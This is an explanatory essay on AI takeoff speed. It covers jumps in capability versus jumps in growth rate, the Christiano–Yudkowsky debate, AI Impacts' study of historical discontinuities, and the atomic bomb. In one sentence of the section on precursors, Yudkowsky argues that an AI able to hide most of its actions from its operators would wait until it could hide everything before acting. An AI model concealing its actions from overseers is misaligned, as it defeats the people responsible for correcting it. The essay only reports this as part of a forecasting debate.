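# AI takeoff speed: the size of capability jumps and the rate of progress

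## Jump size, rate of progress and lead over rivals

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers usually place its start at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, and its end at superintelligence, a system that far outperforms people at nearly all of it. Both points are vague, and estimates of the time between them run from minutes to decades. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued about takeoff speed at length in 2008. People still call their exchange the Foom debate, after Yudkowsky's word for an AI that improves itself explosively. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to the question. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote an essay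 on it that people often refer to in later arguments.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that the best preparation depends on the speed of takeoff. If one team makes a sudden jump, it controls the whole process and does not need to lobby any government, so it matters a great deal that somebody has worked out the technical details in advance. If the change is gradual, more effort should go into being able to steer governments and companies as the systems arrive.

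People who call a takeoff "fast" may mean that a single advance produces a large gain, that gains follow one another quickly, or that the whole takeoff takes little calendar time. If a project made an enormous gain in one week and then went back to its old pace for ten years, one careful person could call the takeoff fast and another could call it slow.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat the speed of capability gain as one of three questions that divide forecasters, along with whether present methods suffice for AGI and how quickly AI will change the economy. They found that differing definitions explain part of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive, but that people who share both definitions and data still reach very different conclusions. Similarly, agreeing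 on what "fast" means would settle some of the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky about takeoff, but a substantive disagreement would remain.

### Jumps in level and jumps in rate

Any comparison requires a measure of capability that rises over time, such as playing strength at a game or the length of the tasks a system can complete. The rate of progress is how fast that measure grows. Doublings per year are a convenient unit because three doublings multiply the measure by eight, whatever its starting value.

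An invention jump is a sudden rise in the level of a capability caused by one advance. If a new algorithm makes every program eight times as efficient overnight, that is an invention jump of three doublings, and growth may then continue at the old rate. A growth-rate jump is a lasting rise in the rate of progress, which need not begin with a sudden rise in level. A laboratory that finds a permanently faster way to run experiments might still be close to its old trend after a week and far ahead of it after two years.

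A discontinuity is an advance well above the earlier trend. Its size is the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same advance, a measure researchers also use for jumps in past technologies. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* uses the word in nearly this sense. It distinguishes a discontinuity from an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research until progress is nearly vertical over a long range. An explosion could follow a period of moderate growth without a discontinuity, and a discontinuity might not lead to an explosion.

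The same work describes several ways a jump might happen. If few breakthroughs remain before AGI, each one covers a large share of the distance. The last piece might also be a missing gear, a part without which the others do little. A computer emulation of a whole human brain is probably like this, since an emulation that is 99% complete would presumably have far less than 99% of the finished version's abilities. Or the first AGI might arrive when far more hardware is available than it needs, so its owners could copy it or speed it up at once.

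Whether a history contains a discontinuity also depends on what one measures, and Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree here. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that somebody will work out how to build a slightly worse version of AGI before anybody builds AGI, and that this version would change the world almost as much. In a published transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky granted that one can always find a precursor after the event, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. He suggested that Bitcoin had no such precursor, meaning a cryptocurrency from a year earlier that used all but one of the same ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions. He also argued that an AI system able to hide 95% of what it does from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide everything before acting, so a small gain in skill could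 produce a large change in behaviour.

These examples show that similar parts do not guarantee similar effects, but they are weaker evidence of how often similar parts have different effects. Bitcoin and Amazon (another of his cases) both won markets in which the leader takes most of the trade, so they favor his argument.

### Bostrom's measure and Christiano's

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. In his formula for the pace of takeoff, the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimization power (the effort that goes into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, partly because AI would supply more and more of it,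 and thought recalcitrance was likely to fall. He therefore concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely.

The formula is true by definition, as the guide points out, so the argument depends on the two expectations. Some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance concern gains that a project can make only once, such as buying much more hardware or letting a system read the whole internet. A comment under the guide objects that developers will probably have used up these gains on the way to human-level AI, and that they are one-off events. The second objection seems more important to me, because a one-off gain raises the level of capability without changing the rate of progress.

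Christiano defined takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and likewise if an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. A four-year doubling takes growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling takes 100%. So even a slow takeoff includes growth about six times as fast as the 3% Christiano started from. He rejected the idea that growth would leap from 3% to 3,000% without a period at 30% in between.

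Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for past exceptions to this pattern, meaning times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled in four times as many. Between 4000 and 3000 BC it doubled in 1,000 years, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC it doubled in 6,000 years, and it had probably never before doubled in as few as 24,000, though records from that period are sparse. He found no later case, so by Christiano's standard even the Industrial Revolution was slow.

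World output is an awkward measure of AI progress, however. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* splits the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else, and notes that the AI part can grow for a long time before it moves the total. Suppose, for illustration, that AI accounts for 1 unit of output in 100 and quadruples every year, while the other 99 units grow by 3% a year. Total output then goes from 100 to 106, 121, 172 and 367 in successive years. It more than doubles in the last year, after rising by less than 80% over the previous four. Christiano's definition makes this a fast takeoff, even though AI output grew at a constant rate throughout.

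Yudkowsky had a different complaint, that the definition gave a poor picture of what he believed. In his exchange with Christiano, he said he mainly expected growth to stay near 5% a year until a superintelligence killed everyone, with no year of 3,000% growth at any point. He expected regulation and reluctant customers to keep output on its trend until then. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, for example, changes little if design was never what delayed vaccines. He was willing to count a superintelligence consuming the solar system as the first one-year doubling, and to argue on those terms that no four-year doubling would come before it.

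### Why "slow" can mean sooner

Christiano held that the main dispute was about the years before superintelligence. If weaker systems are already transforming the economy in those years, a slow takeoff means that AI has a larger and earlier impact. For example, if two curves of AI's impact reach the same height in 2040, but one climbs through the 2030s while the other stays flat until the final month, the climbing curve is higher until they meet.

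Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous because it holds the date of superintelligence fixed, while people who expect a gradual takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later. On a graph that starts from the present, the abrupt curve may peak before the gradual one has risen very far. Both men's graphs are correct given their assumptions about timing, and the open question is whether an abrupt takeoff would bring superintelligence earlier.

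*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that newcomers, including policymakers, will hear "slow" and assume they have plenty of time. Its author expects a gradual takeoff, if anything, to take less calendar time than an abrupt one, because moderately capable AI would already be helping to build better AI. The post recommends the terms "smooth" and "sharp", with "soft" and "hard" as acceptable substitutes.

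Several people replied that those words describe the shape of the curve but not its length. One of them imagined that transformative AI takes 3×10³³ computing operations and superintelligence 10³⁴. Developers could then scale up from one to the other in about a year without any jump, so the takeoff would be smooth and short. Another pointed out that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, and preferred to name a start and an end and estimate the time between them in numbers. That is clumsier in conversation, but it is the only one of these proposals that a reader cannot misread.

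### Two paths in doublings

Suppose a capability has been doubling once a year. On path A, one invention raises it by three doublings at once, and growth then continues at one doubling a year. On path B, the rate rises to four doublings a year and stays there, with no jump.

Path A is ahead at first. After nine months, A has doubled 3.75 times and B three times. After one year, both have doubled four times, to 16 times the starting value. After two years, A has doubled five times (32 times the starting value) and B eight times (256 times).

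Whether A or B had the faster takeoff depends on the measure. A had by far the larger single gain, and B has the higher rate of progress. Which takeoff is shorter depends on where takeoff ends. If it ends after two doublings, A finishes immediately and B takes six months. If it ends after twelve, A takes nine years and B takes three.

The paths are also hard to tell apart when measurements are infrequent. With annual measurements, the capability rises by four doublings in the first year on either path, which puts it three years ahead of the old trend of one doubling a year. Only the second year's measurement, or more frequent ones during the first year, would show whether the level had jumped or the rate had changed.

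### A rival six months behind

Many people ask about takeoff speed because they want to know whether one project could get far ahead of the rest. The lag between two projects is how much later, in calendar time, one reaches a given capability than the other. The capability lead is how much more capable one project is than the other at the same moment.

At the old rate of progress, a rival that follows exactly the same path six months later is half a doubling behind the leader. On path A, the leader's jump raises the lead to 3.5 doublings, roughly an elevenfold advantage. It stays there for six months, until the rival makes the same jump and the lead drops back to half a doubling. On path B, the lead widens steadily over the first six months to two doublings, a fourfold advantage, and stays there, although the rival is still only six months behind.

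| Months after the start | Path A: leader's level | Path A: lead | Path B: leader's level | Path B: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.75 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 24 | 5 | 0.5 | 8 | 2 |

All levels and leads are in doublings. The rows for months 0 and 6 give the position just after the leader's jump and the rival's jump on path A.

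Once both projects grow at the same steady rate, the capability lead equals the rate times the lag. If each grows by *r* doublings a year and the rival is *L* years behind, the leader is at *rt* when the rival is at *r*(*t* − *L*), a difference of *rL*. With a lag of half a year, the lead is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 doublings on path A after the rival has caught up with the jump, and 4 × 0.5 = 2 doublings on path B. During the transitions, the lead is whatever the leader gained over the last *L* years. On path A, those six months include the jump, so the lead is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 doublings.

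*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* argues that a discontinuity would probably put one project in front, because one project would presumably reach it first. It adds that even in an intelligence explosion, progress might accelerate uniformly, so that no project pulls ahead. That is correct if leads are measured in time. But if every project speeds up by the same factor and the time lags between them stay the same, their leads in capability grow by that factor. If the rate of progress quadruples, a lead of half a doubling becomes a lead of two doublings.

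It follows that a project could come to dominate without any jump. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table on a wiki, lists Yudkowsky as expecting both a discontinuity and a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world. It lists Christiano and Hanson as expecting neither, and Kokotajlo as expecting the advantage without the discontinuity. An editor's note there calls Kokotajlo's combination a little weird. It seems odd partly because the table defines a discontinuity as one project suddenly having far better AI than everybody else combined. If the definition leaves out the lead, path B is an ordinary example of a lead without a jump. Whether a lead of two doublings would be enough to dominate anyone depends on what the capability is and what rivals can do with a quarter of it.

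All of this assumes that the rival can follow. If it never finds the invention or the quicker method, it continues at one doubling a year. On path A, the lead then stays at 3.5 doublings, and the lag grows from six months to three and a half years. On path B, the lead is also 3.5 doublings after one year, but it then grows by three more each year, and the lag grows too.

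## Ships, aircraft, missiles and superconductors: jumps measured against past trends

One way to guess whether AI will make a sudden jump is to ask how often other technologies have. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts collected records of ship sizes, bridge spans, travel speeds, explosives and other technologies, and searched them for discontinuities. Katja Grace reported the team's results in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). The project's main page, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), has 38 trends from 21 broad areas, while Grace's post gives the number as 37 at the start and 38 at the end.

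### How an advance becomes a number of years

For each trend, the researchers judged from the data up to a given point whether the measure had been growing linearly (by the same amount each year) or exponentially (by the same percentage each year). They leaned towards exponential when in doubt, and used another shape only when the data very clearly followed it. They then calculated the average rate between some earlier record and the last one before the advance.

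AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a worked example. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses doublings. If a measure had been doubling every 20 years and then rises eightfold in five, those three doublings would have taken 60 years at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 55 years.

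Because the researchers subtract the time that has passed, they would count no discontinuity in a field that stands still for a century and then makes up all the lost progress in one day, though people who lived through that day would probably see one.

AI Impacts ignored jumps worth less than ten years of progress at the earlier rate and called a discontinuity large if it was worth at least a hundred. A researcher then judged whether it was robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation of it. This judgement matters a lot because almost any advance on a nearly flat trend is worth an enormous number of years. Builders had barely improved on the tallest pyramid in four thousand years, so the Eiffel Tower came out about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for tallest structure, but it is not on Grace's list of large, robust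 cases.

### Ten events worth more than a century each

That list has ten events.

| Event | Year | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
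| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
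| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The size of a jump depends partly on the measure chosen. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts used a 140-character message, and by that measure the cable was two thousand years ahead of the past trend.

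Of the 38 trends, 20 contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 12 of the 38 (32%) contained a large, robust one. Large, robust discontinuities accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress, or 38% among the trends that had one.

However, the researchers were looking for jumps. They asked friends and strangers on the internet for examples, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. They collected about ninety suggestions and had not finished investigating around fifty of them. Trends were usually included because somebody suspected they contained a jump, so Grace writes that the 32% could at best inform an upper bound for an arbitrary trend. There is also a bias in the other direction, because the team studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

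The 32% figure counts a jump anywhere in records that often run for centuries, so it is not the chance of a jump at any particular time. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year, or about 1% per decade. That rate is probably too low for a modern technology because most of the jumps happened after 1800, though better records may explain some of this concentration.

Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still fairly rare. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, she said the true frequency is hard to estimate from a search like hers. She also described famous inventions that were less abrupt than their reputation suggests. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was a moderate discontinuity at most, and American cotton production was already rising fast before it. Penicillin caused no visible jump in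 the syphilis figures because the previous drug already worked.

Jumps were much more common in what AI Impacts called product features, such as the size of a ship, which are good to have but not the whole point of the product. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, against 0.7 for the other 22. This fits the idea that a single feature can jump while overall value rises steadily, but the evidence that overall value rises steadily is thin. Only three trends tracked it, and although none of them had a discontinuity, they were also especially hard to measure.

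### Jumps, changes of rate, and both together

The *Great Eastern* is the clearest example of an invention that made a large jump with no further progress for decades, if a very big ship counts as an invention. The British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed her to be about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. The owners apparently never filled her holds, ran her at a loss for years, and sold her for laying telegraph cable. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

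The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, may be a similar case. It fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record that AI Impacts knew of was about one mile. It was inaccurate, carried a small payload, and was meant mostly to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that engineers could have built such a gun some time earlier but had no good reason to. If so, the jump came mostly from new demand for such a gun, with little advance in technical knowledge.

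The land speed record shows a large jump in growth rate with hardly any jump in level. Shortly after the first jet-propelled car, the record went from rising 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising 164, about ninety times as fast. Measured against a straight line through the whole history, no single car was ten years ahead, because the new records came so close together that each was only a modest step beyond the last. Splitting the history into several shorter trends gives discontinuities of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, which are still small compared with the change in growth rate.

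Argon flashes, developed in the 1940s, put the intensity of artificial light about 1,000 years ahead of its earlier trend, but Grace judged the discontinuity not robust. She found the growth afterwards more striking. Light intensity had been rising by about 0.5% a year, and over the next 65 years it rose by an average of 90% a year, mostly because of lasers. This shortened the doubling time from about 140 years to about 13 months.

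A jump in the record temperature for superconductors began a period of faster progress. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below some threshold temperature. The first, discovered in 1911, had a threshold of 4.2 kelvin (K), and the record rose slowly for the next 75 years. Physicists thought the standard theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 K. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic material with a threshold of roughly that temperature, and in 1987 a related one, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, passed 90 K. By 1988 the record for this family of materials, the cuprates, was about 125 K. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the old rate of progress at 0.41 K a year and the later rate at 5.7 K a year. At the old rate, the record would have reached the 1987 level 140 years later than it did.

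Progress then slowed, at least at ordinary pressure. *Research Team Breaks 33-Year Ambient Pressure Superconductivity Record* (James 2026) reports that the 1993 record of 133 K stood until physicists at the University of Houston reached 151 K in 2026. If progress had continued at 5.7 K a year, the record would now be about 320 K, which is above room temperature. The actual gain since 1993 averages 0.55 K a year, close to the rate before the cuprates.

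Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed relatively sharply, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. If the relationship is real, she writes, a jump suggests that further fast progress is likely. She also says that she did not measure the changes carefully and that somebody should check this quick observation before relying on it.

The method itself could produce part of the association. AI Impacts starts a new, faster trend only at the third point, so it compares the first points of any new fast period with the old slow rate. One year of progress at 164 miles per hour a year equals 91 years at 1.8. Unless measurements are frequent, a trend that only became steeper will therefore seem to have jumped as well. Annual measurements cause the same problem on the two paths in the previous section. The 14 cases probably include some in which the rate changed without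 a jump.

### Range before speed: the flight of 1919 and the missile of 1957

Four of the ten events come from measures of speed across the Atlantic. A vehicle counts in these records only if it can get across, and Grace thinks this explains at least the aircraft and missile jumps.

Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. The record was 18.6 knots in 1884 and about 26 knots in 1909. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 26 knots, but early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and the shortest ocean crossing was about 1,600 miles. If the Wrights' aeroplane could have crossed at its top speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the liners, too small a lead for AI Impacts to count as a jump. Even this overstates the lead, because the liners' speeds are averages over a whole voyage.

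Over the next 16 years, engineers improved the speed and range of aircraft. The gains in speed did not affect the Atlantic record until 1919, because no aircraft could cross nonstop. That year, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber across in about 16 hours, averaging 106 knots, around four times the liners' record. This one flight added all the speed that aircraft had gained since 1903 to the record.

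Simple algebra gives the size of a jump like this. Suppose the old technology improves by *r* each year and the new one by *R*, and that the new one has been faster for *w* years when it meets the requirement. Its lead is then (*R* − *r*)*w*, which equals (*R*/*r* − 1)*w* years of progress at the old rate. Aircraft gained about 5 knots a year between 1903 and 1919, and liners about 0.3 knots a year between 1884 and 1909, so *R*/*r* is roughly 17. With *w* at 16 years, the jump is about 250 years. AI Impacts fitted the ship trend differently and got 351 years. Both figures are large even though neither technology improved suddenly.

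A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must be launched faster to go farther. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile fired at 45 degrees travels a distance of *v*²/*g*, where *v* is its launch speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,600 miles, it needs a horizontal speed of about 7,000 knots. Piloted aircraft, which held the record for crossing the Atlantic before missiles, were far slower; the Lockheed Constellation crossed at 288 knots in 1945.

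In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, a ballistic missile that could probably average about 10,000 knots. By Grace's rough calculation, this cut the time needed to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the missile about 500 years ahead of the past trend. The missile's true speed is quite uncertain, but this hardly affects the conclusion that the jump was large. To be less than 100 years ahead, the missile would have had to travel horizontally at under 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres, too soon to cross the ocean.

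There would have been no jump if rockets had improved only as quickly as aircraft, or if aircraft had reached missile speeds first. Grace argues that because rockets were improving faster, someone who watched both trends could plausibly have forecast the jump, since the record was bound to leap once rockets were fast enough to cross an ocean. A forecaster who plotted only the Atlantic record would have had no warning. The hard part is knowing in advance which other trend to watch and what the new technology still lacks. Even a predictable jump could cut the time a city has before an attack arrives from 14 hours to 24 minutes.

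### The *Great Eastern* on two curves

The number of years by which a jump is ahead of the past trend depends on the rate of past progress that researchers assume. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) has no long record of the world's largest ships, so it compares the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's ships of the line, the biggest sailing warships, which had been close to the largest ships afloat. On an exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. She was five times as heavy as any earlier ship, or about 2.3 doublings, so this implies that ships had been doubling in weight only about every 170 years.

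But the warships' growth had been accelerating, and a hyperbola fits it better. A quantity on a hyperbolic curve grows by a larger percentage each year and would become infinite at a definite date, which for this curve is in the late 1860s. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, depending on whether one measures cargo capacity or weight, and the warships had no discontinuity of more than ten years.

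The hyperbola also limits how large any discontinuity can be. If size is inversely proportional to the number of years left before the curve becomes infinite, and 15 years are left, then a ship five times as large as the current record is due when three years are left. If it appears now, it is 12 years early. A ship fifty times as large would still be less than 15 years early, so the discontinuity would have been about the same even if Brunel had built a much larger ship.

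Neither the exponential nor the hyperbolic curve predicted later ship sizes well. The exponential curve implied that other shipbuilders would need about 400 years to catch up with the *Great Eastern*, but they took about 40. The hyperbolic curve predicted ships of unlimited size by about 1870. Nuño Sempere examined the case independently in *Discontinuous Progress*, measured the ship by length (211 metres, almost twice that of earlier ships) and found a discontinuity of about 40 years. The ship can therefore be counted as 400, 40 or 11 years ahead of trend, depending mostly on how fast one thinks ships were already growing.

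### Whether AGI is a likelier place for a jump

Past technologies are a useful guide to AI only if AI resembles them. The two AI trends that AI Impacts examined, chess and image recognition, had no discontinuity of ten years or more. Chess ratings rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a program four years ahead of trend stands out on the graph. AlexNet, a neural network that made an important advance in labelling images in 2012, was a few years ahead of a trend that was only two years old. Ten years is a high threshold for records this short, and a project that gained four years in one step might be very hard to catch.

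AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews eleven arguments that a jump in progress is unusually likely around AGI. The group finds none of them convincing, but it considers the question open and describes what would change its mind.

Several of the arguments hold that one discovery could be enough, because intelligence might rest on a simple method that somebody will find in a single step. Evolution may have found it fairly quickly. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and that large jumps have remained rare. It would want reasons to think both that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps. The later study offers a little support for the second claim, since nuclear weapons and YBa₂Cu₃O₇ both came soon after a major discovery in basic physics. But Grace estimated that the twentieth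 century had about 70 scientific discoveries of similar importance, including penicillin, for which her team found no jump.

Others expect a jump because the owners of the first AGI could copy it at once. AI Impacts answers that almost every product is expensive to design and cheap to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each it replaces a slightly worse player. Copying can therefore amplify a jump that has already happened, but it is hard to see how it could cause one. This argument holds if a slightly worse system is already in wide use when the first AGI arrives, and Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether one will be.

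AI Impacts also considers whether the first AGI might score well on some measure where nothing scored before. The first aeroplane, for example, was 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build an albatross-sized one first. The group replies that wherever this matters, a broader measure should already exist. If AGI suddenly had an ability that could transform the economy, it would also cause a jump in how well people can turn resources into profit, and important measures like that one rarely jump. On AI that speeds up its own improvement, the group objects that feedback loops are common but very few run fast enough or long enough to dominate everything else.

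The remaining arguments are about thresholds. Steady improvement in boats can suddenly make the next island reachable, and steady improvement in AI could likewise produce a sudden jump in economic value or military power. AI Impacts responds with an example about guns. Suppose a gun that fires at 500 metres per second is worth a hundred times as much as a slower one. Manufacturers will then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build it, so buyers get a far better gun at a far higher price, and value for money hardly jumps even though speed does. This requires manufacturers to know about the threshold beforehand and to be able to reach it by spending more.

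AI Impacts wrote these replies before it had finished the historical study. At that point it had verified about five discontinuities of more than ten years and called the base rate for all technologies extremely low. The finished study found 88, from 63 events. Although the researchers had gone looking for discontinuities, Grace revised her estimate of how common they are upwards. This weakens any reply that rests mainly on the rarity of jumps.

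The later work most strengthens the argument about uneven skills. To replace a person at a job, a machine must be good enough at every part of it, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough for every road, they may be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts thought it had answered this argument, unless it had missed a pattern of similar jumps elsewhere. The 1919 flight looks a lot like part of such a pattern, since aircraft were already much faster than ships and lacked only the range.

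People can often use a machine for the parts of a job it does well and do the rest themselves, which might prevent a similar jump in AI. Drivers already let computers navigate, so self-driving cars will not bring a sudden improvement in navigation. AI Impacts accepts that some abilities cannot be combined this way, just as an ocean liner could not use an aeroplane's speed. If a computer could drive very fast but not safely, a human driver could not use its speed.

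## The atomic bomb: a large jump made by a secret project

The atomic bomb is a common example of a sudden technological jump. The relative effectiveness factor of an explosive is the number of kilograms of TNT that would produce the same explosion as one kilogram of it. Over roughly a thousand years, chemists raised this figure from about 0.5 to about 2. Grace reports that the first nuclear weapons, in 1945, reached about 4,500.

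That is two doublings in a thousand years, then eleven more in a single step. On these rounded figures, eleven doublings at the old rate would have taken five to six thousand years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gets the 7,000 years listed for the bomb in the previous section. Assuming a straight-line trend instead, or leaving out the earliest gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years. These estimates slightly understate the jump because they count the weight of the whole nuclear bomb but only the filling of a conventional one.

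Explosives also improved much faster after 1945. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace 2015) reports that by 1960 the best explosive was 5 million times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. That is ten more doublings in fifteen years, or one every eighteen months. Each doubling had previously taken about five centuries. In this report's terms, the bomb was both an invention jump and a growth-rate jump.

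### Why the first bomb was so powerful

Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons release it by changing the nucleus, where much stronger forces act. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) reports that a kilogram of TNT stores 4.6 megajoules and a kilogram of hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel it lists, stores 142. A kilogram of uranium stores about 80 million. That is some 17 million times as much as TNT, so a bomb could waste nearly all of uranium's energy and still release thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as any chemical explosive.

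However, a better source of energy does not guarantee a jump. The first jet cars were only a modest step beyond earlier cars. Grace thinks the first nuclear weapons had to be a larger step, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which must hit other nuclei before they escape. If there is too little material, or it is too loosely packed, the reaction dies out and there is no nuclear explosion.

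A commenter under her post objected that engineers can make very weak nuclear weapons. A bomb made from low-grade plutonium would blow itself apart early and release less than a kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT), and the United States later built a small weapon, the Davy Crockett, with a yield of only 10 tons. A reply pointed out that power per unit of weight is what matters, and that the Davy Crockett does much better on that measure. So does a failed bomb. Fat Man, the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, had a yield of about 20 kilotons. If an equally heavy bomb had yielded only half a kiloton, it would still have had a factor of over 100, more than fifty times that of the best chemical explosive. The critical mass may have made the jump larger, but the difference between chemical and nuclear energy was enough to cause one. AI Impacts also considers that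 difference the main cause.

Physicists also realized late that nuclear weapons were possible. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) gives a simple explanation of why progress is usually smooth. Projects get a little cheaper every year, and people start each one when it first becomes worth doing, so hardly anything is a great bargain by the time somebody does it. But nobody had considered nuclear weapons and rejected them as too expensive. A few years before the first bomb, most physicists did not think such a weapon was possible, and as soon as governments took the idea seriously, it seemed to justify enormous spending.

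The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. But the money probably affected the date of the jump more than its size. A smaller programme would have taken longer, and its first bomb would still have used nuclear energy.

### The cost of an explosion

Early atomic bombs cost more than conventional explosives of equal power. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 per ton around 1920, and enough ammonium nitrate to produce the same explosion cost about $5,600. An early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, counting only the cost of making one more bomb. The figure rises to $111,000 if the full project cost is spread over the nine bombs that the United States had built by the end of its 1946 tests.

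The evidence for these prices is weak. The figure for an extra bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission whether he knew what his bomb cost. The TNT price comes from a congressional hearing and covers only the explosive, not the rest of the bomb. AI Impacts has no long record of earlier prices, so it cannot calculate a discontinuity. It concludes only that a sudden improvement in value for money is unlikely.

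Grace adds that one plane could deliver a nuclear weapon, whereas a conventional raid of the same power needed many, and that planes and crews seem to have cost much more than bombs. The cost of destroying a city may therefore have fallen abruptly even though the cost of explosive energy did not. A forecaster tracking only the price of explosives would have missed what made the weapon important.

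### From fission to the first test

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord studied the history of the bomb for lessons about other powerful technologies. He writes that the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret because of its military uses. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea in 1934. Enrico Fermi's team split uranium nuclei that year without realising it, believing they had made new, heavier elements. The German chemist Otto Hahn did not discover fission until December 1938, and he published almost immediately.

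After that, the idea of a chain reaction was easy to think of, and Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all had it within about a week of one another. Szilard asked the others to keep quiet, but Joliot-Curie's team published two articles in *Nature*. The second, in April 1939, showed that fission releases enough neutrons to sustain the reaction. A week later, the *New York Times* discussed the possibility of huge fission explosions, and on the same day German officials held a secret meeting about fission.

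So the central idea was public six years before the first bomb. The United States later kept secret whether a bomb was practical, how to build one, and how much effort it was putting in. That effort was small for several years. President Roosevelt supported the work from 1939, but the committee in charge was short of money and badly run. American physicists spent two years considering only a bomb that used slow neutrons, which would have blown itself apart before much of the uranium could react. British scientists found that fast neutrons would work and sent a report, but the head of the American committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied.

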